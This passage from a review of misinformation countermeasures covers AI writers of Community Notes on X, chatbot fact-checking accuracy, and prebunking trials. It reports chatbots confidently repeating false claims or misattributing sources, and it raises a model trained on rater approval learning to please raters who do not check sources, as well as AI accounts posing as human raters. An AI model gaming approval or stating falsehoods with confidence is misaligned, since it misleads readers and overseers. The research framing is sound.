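| Ratings of "helpful", left-leaning raters | 80% | 68% |
| Ratings of "helpful", neutral raters | 90% | 77% |
| Ratings of "helpful", right-leaning raters | 73% | 67% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Share of notes that became public | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Median time to become public | 7.4 hours | 5.9 hours |

Raters in every camp liked the AI's notes better, yet fewer of them became public. The most likely reason is that they tended to come later. X showed posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, while volunteers could write a note as soon as they saw a post. Where both kinds of note existed, 66% of the human ones came first, and early notes collect more ratings. When Li and Bakker compared only notes written within an hour of each other, 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human notes became public. The AI notes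 in that small sample became public about an hour sooner, but this could be chance.

Raters thought the AI used better sources and more neutral language. Their most distinctive complaint was that a note wasn't needed, often because the system had corrected a joke. The AI had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated material, for which it lacked specialized tools such as reverse image search. This gap is serious because AI has increased the number of such fakes more than any other kind of falsehood.

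### The platform's own writer

The largest AI writer by far belongs to the platform. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. All six work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company that runs the program, so they are assessing their own product. They have released its code, and outsiders can check many of the counts against X's public data.

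The system, called the Community Writer, uses one model to predict which posts could earn a public note. Two versions of Grok then research each chosen post and draft notes, and other models discard weak drafts. During rating, another model checks the ratings every minute and deletes the note if it looks likely to fail. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became public.

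Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer proposed a note first on 60% of the posts where it and another writer both proposed one, leaving out notes it later deleted. Compared with other AI writers only, it was first on 95%. These figures show who was first, but the paper does not report how many hours passed before readers saw the notes, which is what matters for spread. The Community Writer's public notes got 55% of all views of public notes, and about 13% more views per note than everyone else's. Miller and colleagues attribute this to speed, but the system also picks posts partly by how much attention they are getting.

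Its data on incoming posts give more information about delay. X sorts questioned posts into four lists. The three shorter ones depend on users pressing a button to request a note, and their posts had a median age of nine to ten hours when they reached the AI. If posts still spread as they did in Chuai's data, these had already received most of their reposts by then. The longest list also includes posts with weaker signs of doubt, such as a single user asking Grok whether a post is true. Half of its posts arrived within about three hours of being published, and a tenth within nine minutes.

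Acting sooner makes it harder to pick out the posts that need correction. The longest list holds about 24,400 posts a day, and most need no correction, so the Community Writer discards 83% of them before its writing models read them. The full list includes 73.4% of the posts on which people wrote successful notes, but only 55.8% remain after this filtering. About a quarter of the posts on which the system succeeded came from this list, and most of the others reached it later.

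The clearer gain is in coverage. The number of notes becoming public each day, counting AI and human writers together, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. In June, 42% of the posts with a public note had no note proposed by a person. Some volunteers may have held back because a good AI note was already there, so some of these posts might have been corrected anyway. A late note is still better than none, though Slaughter's table suggests the improvement is small if the note arrives on the second day.

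### Waiting for raters

Writing a correction faster doesn't shorten the wait for raters to agree on it. Suppose users take three hours to flag a post, a volunteer takes one hour to write a note, raters take five hours to agree on it, and X takes one hour to process and display it. The correction appears after ten hours, or after nine if an AI writes the note instantly.

Laprevotte argues that choosing notes is now the main bottleneck, and traces part of it to the scoring formula. To avoid publishing a note on the strength of a few lucky ratings, X's software in effect gives every note about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. For a note with k real ratings,

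score = average surplus × k / (k + 9),

where the surplus is how far ratings exceed what the software would expect from those raters, after allowing for slant. The note that everyone rated 1 in the earlier example had a surplus of 0.6. With 10 ratings it scores 0.32 and stays hidden. It needs 18 to pass 0.40, even if nobody ever objects to it.

Many good notes never reach this threshold. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had met X's other main conditions but not this one. About a third would have passed if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no ratings from established volunteers after their first day.

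Laprevotte proposes publishing a new note once the evidence from its raters is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence behind five notes that X has already published. The measures include support and opposition in each camp, so agreement across camps still counts. Applied to 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, the rule would have published three-quarters of the notes that X published, plus 35,945 others. People whom X had asked to rate notes at random called the additional notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the notes that only X published.

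The gain in speed was modest, typically 0.9 hours where both systems published a note. The average gain was 9.3 hours because the rule helped most with the slowest notes, but a note that moves from the second day to the first still arrives after most reposts have happened. The rule would also make it harder for a coordinated group to block good notes, but easier for one to get its own published.

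X's other attempt to combine AI with volunteers has run into the same shortage. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted "collaborative notes", which volunteers rate and comment on and Grok then revises. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analyzed all 19,146 versions up to early May. Revision improved the notes, but only 1.8% became public, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. Each revision needs new ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back for the second. Half of the collaborative notes attracted five raters or fewer. Objections to AI in principle made up 4.8% of the volunteers' comments.

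AI can produce more public notes from the same number of ratings. Because the Community Writer filters its drafts and deletes failing notes early, it produced 52% of public notes in June using 22% of all ratings. Of the ratings on its notes, 29% went to notes that became public, compared with 17% for the best human writers.

### When AI writes the posts or the ratings

That efficiency has to keep pace with the number of falsehoods. As a rough example, if volunteers supply 100,000 ratings a day and a successful note uses 57, the median for published notes in Laprevotte's data, then raising the share of ratings that go to successful notes from 17% to 29% would increase the number of posts corrected each day from about 300 to about 510. But if the number of misleading posts also rose by 70%, the share corrected would be no higher than before. Language models can increase the supply of posts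 much faster than X can recruit raters.

Posts with few views are a harder problem than large numbers of posts. In practice, a note needs ten ratings from volunteers who have looked at the post. A note on one post with 100,000 views will probably get them, but notes on fifty AI-written versions with 2,000 views each may not, although the total audience is the same. The Community Writer deliberately skips posts with little visibility to save ratings. X automatically copies a public note to other posts with the same picture or link, which works for a recycled photograph but wouldn't work for fifty newly generated ones.

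Letting AI rate notes as well would remove the longest wait, because a thousand model accounts could rate a note within seconds, but X has left rating to people. The formula treats agreement between opposed camps as good evidence because people who disagree about politics seldom make the same mistake for the same reason. Copies of one model told to play a conservative and a progressive would share the model's errors, so their agreement would be about as weak as evidence as agreement among ten accounts run by one operator. AI accounts posing as human volunteers would be worse, since they could build up a record of disagreeing and then agree when it suited their owner. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a small coordinated minority of raters kept helpful notes from appearing.

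AI already has some influence over the ratings. Models trained on past ratings decide which of the Community Writer's notes volunteers see, and one version of Grok was trained further to write notes that raters will like. Raters' approval is a reasonable stand-in for accuracy as long as they check the sources, but a system trained on approval could learn to please raters who don't. In Li and Bakker's trial, raters who found fault with a note marked it as incorrect about as often when an AI had written it (24.0%) as when a person had (22.6%). Fact-checkers could learn more by checking a random sample of AI notes, as the reviewers did with the vaccine notes.

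The program also needs its volunteers to stay. Indicator reported that the number of people writing at least one note in a given month fell by 8.4% in 2025, though AI writers arrived only in the last third of the year, so they can't explain much of the fall. Laprevotte cites a finding that people whose first note became public were far more likely to write another. If fast AI notes leave beginners with fewer chances to have a note made public, some may give up, and X would lose them as raters as well as writers.

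## What chatbots say when people ask about a false claim

A reader who doubts a post can ask a chatbot about it right away. On X, people do this publicly by tagging Grok under the post, often with the words "is this true?". In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 such questions from January and February 2026. Half of Grok's answers came within 59 seconds. Only 3.3% of the questioned posts also got a public Community Note, which volunteers have to agree on, and those notes typically appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok.

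Grok's answer reaches far fewer people than a public note, because everyone who sees the post sees the note once it appears, while the answer is one reply among many. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that these answers often have small audiences. In an invented example, 100,000 people see a false post, and 500 of them ask Grok or read its reply. Even if the reply completely undoes the post's effect on those 500, it removes only 0.5% of the post's total effect. A note that appears after 60,000 people have seen the post, and undoes a quarter of the effect on the other 40,000, removes 10%.

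Grok may also be drawing effort away from Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that note requests, active volunteers, new notes and ratings all fell below their earlier trend in the three months after Grok's launch on X in March 2025. Other changes at X could have contributed. But if people are asking Grok instead of writing or rating notes, they get answers faster while other readers see fewer public notes.

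### How often Grok is right

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity's bot for fact-checks on X between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. A newer version, which Wack and Warren summarize, used 188 posts and found that Grok-3 agreed with the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another (59.3%).

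Grok and Perplexity contradicted each other on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated, with one calling the post true and the other false. In Wack and Warren's sample, 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or included a link, while 59.8% mentioned only unnamed reports or searches, so readers often had little to check.

People seem to ask about true posts as often as false ones. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and rated 51.4% of them true. A Perplexity model's verdicts on a sample of the posts matched 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, so a bias toward rating posts true probably doesn't fully explain the even split. X doesn't display Community Notes that confirm a post, so they can't help people who doubt something true. Volunteers still wrote 2,981 such notes on the questioned posts.

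A useful chatbot has to recognize true claims as well as false ones. The best-known tests use only false claims, so a chatbot that answered "false" to everything would get a perfect score on them but would be wrong about half the time on X.

### Thirty questions about foreign propaganda

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test that the US broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The researchers used 15 false stories that China, Iran and Russia, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote a neutral question, such as whether the event happened, and a leading question that assumed it had, such as why it happened. In mid-July 2026 they put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all of which had web access.

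On average, the chatbots rejected the false story about three-quarters of the time, failing in about 45 of 180 answers. To pass, an answer had to correct the user at the start, assess the claim or its source accurately, and reach the right conclusion, and NPR counted partial success as failure.

Leading questions are harder for a chatbot to handle because a direct answer to "why did this happen?" accepts that it did, so the chatbot has to contradict the user first. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all the chatbots rejected the premise.

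Even neutrally worded questions could get bad answers. When the researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment there, Meta AI credited the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian websites had spread a fake video in the magazine's name. Meta AI didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation, and it repeated this at the end.

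NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines, this time counting an answer as a failure only if it did nothing to challenge the false story. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often, even though the test favored search engines, which passed with one sound link that a reader might not click.

The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and rejected the false story most of the time. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and usually failed to reject it, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. These summaries matter because people see them without choosing to ask an AI.

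Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use and that many of the "failed" answers included helpful links. The test was also small. A chatbot with a true success rate of 75% could, by chance, score anywhere from about 60% to 90% on 30 questions. The results are therefore better evidence about chatbots as a group than about any one of them.

### Guessing instead of declining

NewsGuard's regular audits are a harder test for chatbots. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that they use malicious prompts, which try to get around a model's safeguards, as well as neutral and leading ones. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell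 from 31% to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*.

| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Rejected the false claim | 51% | 65% |

Both right and wrong answers became more common because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. They repeated the false claim in 18 of the 69 questions they answered in 2024, or 26%. If they had answered every question with that accuracy, the failure rate would have been 26%, so ending refusals accounts for roughly half of the rise to 35%. It may account for more, since the questions they used to decline were probably harder. In January 2026 the rate for eleven chatbots was a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), though each audit uses different claims.

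NewsGuard first published results for named chatbots in its August 2025 audit. The last column of the next table shows the share of answers to news questions that had a significant problem of any kind. Those figures come from a study by European public broadcasters, described in Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025).

| Chatbot | Repeated false claims, August 2025 | News answers with a significant problem, October 2025 |
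|---|---|---|
| Pi (Inflection) | 57% | |
| Perplexity | 47% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 40% | 36% |
| Meta AI | 40% | |
| Copilot | 37% | 37% |
| Le Chat (Mistral) | 37% | |
| Gemini | 17% | 76% |
| Claude | 10% | |

Gemini was among the best chatbots at rejecting false claims but by far the worst in the broadcasters' study, mostly because 72% of its answers had missing or wrong attributions. A chatbot can therefore judge a claim correctly but give the reader poor grounds for trusting its answer. Small gaps in the NewsGuard column mean little because, judging by the percentages, each chatbot was tested on 30 prompts. Claude's 10% is three bad answers and Gemini's 17% is five.

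Newer models still make many errors on politics. In May 2026 the company Forum AI published the results of asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 news questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Forum AI also found that 90% of these answers failed, but that figure includes bias and poor choice of sources, which are harder to judge objectively. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the chatbots often gave wrong answers confidently, so readers could not judge an answer's quality by its tone.

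### News that nobody has checked yet

Some of the stories in the NPR test were months old, so other sites had had time to refute them. Full Fact (2026) tested chatbots on newer claims. Starting in February 2026, its staff asked Grok, ChatGPT and several versions of Gemini a neutral question about each claim just before publishing a fact-check of it. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. This is a count of errors, so it can't be compared with NPR's failure rate.

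Many of the errors involved pictures and videos. Grok, ChatGPT and one version of Gemini accepted a fake picture of people forming a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Grok and ChatGPT said that footage of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv. Chatbots also rejected real footage. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, said that a real video of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated.

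Some errors continued after Full Fact published the correct answer. Grok still described the human-chain picture as real, and two versions of Gemini did the same with a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission. A published fact-check helps only if the chatbot finds it and connects it to the picture.

NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* also found a high rate of false answers in June 2025, when the Israel–Iran war broke out and two Minnesota lawmakers were shot. Reliable information about such events is scarce or arrives late, and a chatbot that searches the web finds whatever has been posted. People still ask chatbots about these events as they unfold. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the Digital Forensic Research Lab analyzed more than 100,000 posts in which people asked Grok about the war during its first three days.

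Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* evaluates chatbots on claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already judged. Extra reasoning barely improved the answers, web search improved them somewhat, and a curated collection of evidence helped most. A chatbot can cut the time it takes to deliver a correction to about a minute, but it still depends on someone having gathered the evidence, which is usually the slow part when a claim is only an hour old.

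### Pages planted for chatbots to find

Propagandists can fill gaps in information before reliable sources do. In August 2025, NewsGuard tested chatbots on a claim from Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, that the leader of Moldova's parliament, Igor Grosu, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The Decoder reports that chatbots repeated the claim as fact.

The NPR test suggests this doesn't happen often in English. The chatbots and AI summaries cited state-controlled or state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them, so AI did not make those sites more prominent. Claude's failed answers, however, included more state-aligned sources than its successful ones. Those sources may have misled the model, or the stories may have been obscure and had little coverage elsewhere, which would have made both bad sources and wrong answers more likely.

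Wack told NPR that his research supports the importance of coverage, because AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were sparse. He and others also found that chatbots may do much better once fact-checking articles enter their training data. Attempts to mislead chatbots should therefore work best with stories that nobody else writes about, and few people ask about those stories.

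The balance of sources is worse in some languages. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, tested ten chatbots in seven languages and found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, although these rates count refusals as well as false answers. In a *Nature* study cited by NPR, models answered the same questions about China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English. The researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little press freedom. A government that controls its own media can influence chatbots this way without planting material for them.

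Checking the links helps, but the linked source may not support the answer. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were made up.

### Whether the answers improve people's judgment

An early experiment suggested that chatbots' fact-checks don't help people tell true headlines from false ones. DeVerna and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed Americans political headlines along with fact-checks written by ChatGPT 3.5. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT had wrongly called them false, and false headlines more when its answer was uncertain. Fact-checks written by humans did help.

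The model's errors explain much of this. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyzes the data, reports that ChatGPT 3.5 recognized 90% of the false headlines. Of the true ones, it was unsure about 65%, called 20% false, and judged the remaining 15% correctly. A test with only false headlines would have missed its poor performance on true ones.

Later trials used better models and found benefits. In an experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, in which fact-checks still improved discernment when readers knew AI had been involved.

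He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, separately measured the effects of a chatbot's right and wrong verdicts on trust in headlines. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each headline, and then rated the headline again. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1, searched the web and began every answer with a verdict.

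| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, experiment 1 | Change in trust, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True (right) | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False (right) | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |

For true headlines, a wrong verdict from the chatbot influenced people as much as a right one, which suggests that they couldn't tell right verdicts from wrong ones. For false headlines, a wrong verdict had less effect than a right one, perhaps because some of the headlines sounded implausible whatever the chatbot said.

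The table also shows how accurate a chatbot has to be to do more good than harm. Let p be the share of true headlines that it labels correctly, and suppose that it calls the rest false. In the first experiment, average trust in true headlines would then change by

0.93 × p − 0.96 × (1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above about 51%. For false headlines, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 37%. The chatbots were right 80% to 91% of the time, well above both. ChatGPT 3.5, at 15% on true headlines, was far below the threshold. These chatbots had instructions to cite fact-checking sites where possible, however, and half of the headlines were false stories that such sites had already covered. An ordinary chatbot facing a new rumor would have less to draw on.

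He and colleagues gave one chatbot a left-leaning persona and sources, and the other a right-leaning persona and sources. The slant made little difference to how much people changed their minds, except that a politically distant chatbot was less able to persuade people of true headlines that went against their views. Renault and colleagues, by contrast, found that Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to fact-checks when they knew that Grok had written them, but not when they knew that Perplexity had. Grok's public reputation may matter more to people than the slant of its answers.

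People don't seem to learn much from having a chatbot judge claims for them. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI lowered belief in false stories but did not build a lasting ability to spot new ones. People would therefore need a correction for each new claim.

How a chatbot talks also affects whether people believe it. In a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, 477 people chose a question to ask what they thought was a new AI health assistant, which always gave incorrect information. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that people found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even when the claims were absurd, such as that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer.

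The researchers also tested ways to help people check the answers. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a verification button, some could click one if they wished, and the rest had none of these. The icon did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked. They may have been more suspicious to begin with, which would exaggerate the optional button's apparent benefit.

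Every answer in the experiment was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether a button would also make people doubt correct answers. That matters if half of the posts people ask about are true. A button also needs evidence behind it, and about 70% of Grok's answers on X included no named source or link.

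## Warning people before they meet a falsehood

Unlike a correction, a warning given beforehand doesn't have to catch up with a falsehood. The false post in the earlier worked example reached 28,745 people in seven rounds because 10.2% of its viewers reshared it. If a warning had made every viewer a tenth less likely to reshare, the post would have reached about 15,300, because the reduction applies in every round, including the first. If only one viewer in ten had received the warning, the post would still have reached about 27,000. Prebunking therefore has to reach a large share of the audience, and its effect has to last until the falsehood arrives, which may be months later.

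### A warning and a weakened example

Most prebunking rests on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. An inoculation warns people that someone will try to mislead them, shows them a weakened example of the attempt, and explains why it is wrong. The warning is supposed to motivate people to resist, and the example gives them practice at it.

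Some inoculations prepare people for a single claim. In an experiment in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025), some people read only a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans cause global warming. It lowered their estimate of expert agreement from 84.3% to 79.5%. Others first read a text that explained the consensus and rebutted the petition's argument. After they had also read the petition, their estimate rose from 84.7% to 92.1%.

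A warning about a specific falsehood works only if its writer knows which falsehood is coming. The alternative is to teach people to recognize a technique that many falsehoods share, such as frightening language, so they can spot it in new stories. The teacher also doesn't have to rule on disputed facts. However, a technique is only a clue, because honest people also use frightening language and some falsehoods are stated calmly.

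### Five videos and a YouTube advertisement

*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known test of teaching people to recognize manipulation techniques. The researchers worked with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to make five animated videos of about 90 seconds each. Each video explained one technique with harmless, funny examples, to avoid putting off supporters of any party.

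In six experiments, 6,464 Americans watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one about freezer burn. They then rated how manipulative and trustworthy ten invented posts were, and whether they would share them. Each post had a version that used the technique and a neutral version, and each person saw one of the two at random. The researchers measured discernment as the gap between a person's ratings of neutral and manipulative posts. The table gives the improvement in discernment, in standard deviations, for the first five experiments.

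| Technique | Recognizing it | Judging trustworthiness | Choosing what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Arguments that contradict each other | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (could be zero) |
| False choice between two options | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (could be zero) | 0.11 (could be zero) |
| Attacking the person, not the argument | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

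An improvement of 0.49 means that the typical viewer scored better than about 69% of the people who had watched the freezer video. For sharing, the improvement was 0.21, which means the typical viewer scored better than about 58%. The benefit was smaller for questions further from what the video taught, and smallest for sharing, which matters most for spread. People reported only what they intended to share.

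The researchers then ran the videos about emotional language and false choices as YouTube ads, aimed at Americans who had recently watched political or news videos. About 967,000 people watched one for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube showed some of them a headline and asked which technique, if any, it contained. One headline presented a false choice by claiming that caffeine either prevents sleep for four hours or does nothing. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen a video.

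Viewers recognized the technique about 5% more often. The standardized effect was 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect that mattered. That adds at most about one right answer for every 20 people. At 5 cents a view, each additional person who could name the technique a day later cost roughly a dollar, if those who answered were typical viewers. The trial did not measure what anyone watched, believed or shared afterwards.

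### Instagram, X and simulated feeds

A later trial reported a much larger gain. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, used an Instagram advertisement to show young adults in the UK a 19-second video about emotional manipulation. The video's weakened example of manipulation was the made-up headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". Between one and ten days later, a poll asked people to identify the manipulation in another headline. Of those who had seen the video, 59.6% got it right, compared with 38.2% of a control group. Five months later the gap was 22 points.

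These numbers probably overstate the effect. Instagram's advertising system doesn't allow proper random assignment, and only people who had watched at least half of the video could join the treated group. The researchers argue that the decision to answer the poll affected both groups equally, but people in the treated group were about four times as likely to answer. To get 403 answers from each group, the researchers had to show the poll to 188,137 people in the control group and only 45,285 in the treated group. People in the treated group may have been more interested in the subject to begin with, and more likely to get the question right without any video.

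The lack of fading supports the same conclusion, because the benefits of inoculation usually shrink over time. Maertens and colleagues measured the effects of different formats over a month, again in standard deviations.

| Inoculation | Straight after | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about the climate consensus | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| The same text, read again after about 8 days | | | 0.48 |
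| Online game about six techniques | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be zero) | No reliable effect |

Their videos also still had an effect after a month, but other researchers found that the effect of the emotional-language video disappeared within 48 hours. How well people remembered the lesson predicted how long its effect lasted better than how motivated they were to resist. *False and Misleading Information* (Baird, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review for the British government, concludes that strong evidence supports prebunking but that it needs boosters. Differences between the people who answered could partly explain a gap that is as wide after five months as after one week.

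Recognizing a technique in a poll is also different from acting on that knowledge. The most direct test of real behavior is *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025). It covered 967,640 Twitter (now X) accounts that followed people who had posted tweets flagged as misleading. Half were supposed to see the emotional-language video as an advertisement, and the other half a video about how children learn. The researchers found no meaningful change in what the accounts then posted and retweeted. In the pilot, 0.47% of the links posted in each group went to unreliable sites.

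The trial can't show that the video does nothing, because Twitter's privacy rules prevented the researchers from targeting particular accounts, and they estimate that only about 7.5% of the people on their list saw an advertisement. If the video had halved the number of unreliable links its viewers posted, the rate for the whole treated group would have fallen from 0.47% to about 0.45%, which random variation could easily hide. The researchers also found that they could get significant results, some in the wrong direction, by changing the number of hours they counted, which is a reason to be careful with any field trial that reports a single time window.

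Simulated feeds avoid the problem of exposure, since everyone in the treated group gets the video. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments in which 3,832 people scrolled through such a feed, and some had to watch the emotional-language video partway through. The video made no difference to how much people liked or shared emotional posts when the posts were real tweets, and it didn't reduce sharing when the feed consisted of invented posts using several techniques. It reduced the sharing of manipulative posts, by 0.16 standard deviations, only when every invented post was either an example of emotional manipulation or its neutral counterpart. People had learned the lesson but seem to have applied it only when the feed kept reminding them of it.

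Inoculation worked better in another simulated feed. In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) showed real misinformation posts to 2,430 people in the UK and found that inoculation reduced engagement with the posts. So the outcome depends on the lesson and on what else is in the feed.

### Better judgment or more suspicion

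Another limitation of the YouTube and Instagram trials is that every headline used a manipulation technique, so a viewer who had simply become suspicious of all headlines would also have scored better. The main dispute in this field is whether prebunking improves judgment or only spreads distrust.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, separates the ability to discriminate, written d′, from bias toward one answer, written c. A radar operator can catch more enemy planes by reading the screen better or by raising the alarm at every flicker. Likewise, a reader can reject more false headlines by judging better or by rejecting more headlines of every kind. Both d′ and c can be calculated from the share of true headlines that people judge true, T, and the share of false headlines that they judge true, F.

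d′ = z(T) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(T) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means people are better at telling true from false, and a higher c means they are more suspicious. In an invented example, people judge 100 true and 100 false headlines.

| | True headlines judged true | False headlines judged true | d′ | c |
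|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 |
| After a lesson that only adds suspicion | 50 | 16 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| After a lesson that only improves judgment | 77 | 23 | 1.5 | 0 |

The suspicious group catches 84 of the 100 false headlines, while the group with better judgment catches only 77. A test that used only false headlines would therefore rank the worse lesson first.

Subtracting the rating for false headlines from the rating for true ones doesn't fully separate better judgement from greater suspicion. Suppose trusting people judge 84% of true headlines and 50% of false ones to be true, a gap of 34 points. If they become more suspicious without judging any better, the figures could fall to 69% and 31%. The gap would grow to 38 points, although their ability to tell true from false, measured by d′, would still be 1.0. The effects that Roozenbeek and colleagues reported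 in 2022 are gaps of this kind, so greater suspicion could explain some of the improvement.

Added suspicion does more damage when most news is true. Suppose 95 of every 100 headlines people see are true. For every 100 headlines, the suspicious group in the table would reject 18 more true ones than before and believe about one fewer false one. Many people may also be too suspicious already. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, pooled 303 results from 67 papers. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in all but five of the results, but in 203 they erred more often by doubting true news than by believing false news.

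How harmful each error is also depends on the claim. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) consider it more harmful, for example, to wrongly doubt that COVID-19 vaccines work than to wrongly believe that 5G phone towers cause the disease.

### The reanalysis and the replies

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used signal detection theory to reanalyze five earlier studies of two online games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. In *Bad News*, which more than a million people have played, players try to win followers by spreading misinformation and learn six techniques for doing so. Earlier researchers had reported that players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game, but the reanalysis found that they rated true headlines as less reliable too. Where the true and false headlines were comparable,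 the games made people more suspicious but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

Participants in these studies rated headlines on a scale, often from 1 to 7, which allows a more precise measure than d′. The researchers treat each point on the scale in turn as the line between "false" and "true", plot the share of true headlines rated "true" against the share of false ones, and measure the area under the curve. The area is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who always rates true headlines above false ones.

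In one study that did not fit this pattern, *Bad News* improved the ability of 1,002 people in India to tell true headlines from false ones by 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so the later set may have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the test with the same headlines and 150 Indian participants, but gave half of them the sets in the opposite order. The area under the ROC curve, which measures this ability, was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. The researchers acknowledge that each set had only two true headlines and six false ones, that there was no control group, and that 150 people are too few to detect a small improvement. Another independent test, by Graham and colleagues in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, also found that players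 became more suspicious but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

In a Swedish classroom study, by contrast, the average area under the ROC curve rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after 516 pupils played *Bad News*. That would cut the chance of ranking a false headline above a true one from 13% to 9%. Seabrooke and colleagues call this a negligible effect of 0.06 standard deviations, but that figure is inconsistent with the averages and significance test they report. The study had no control group, so some of the gain could have come from seeing the same headlines twice.

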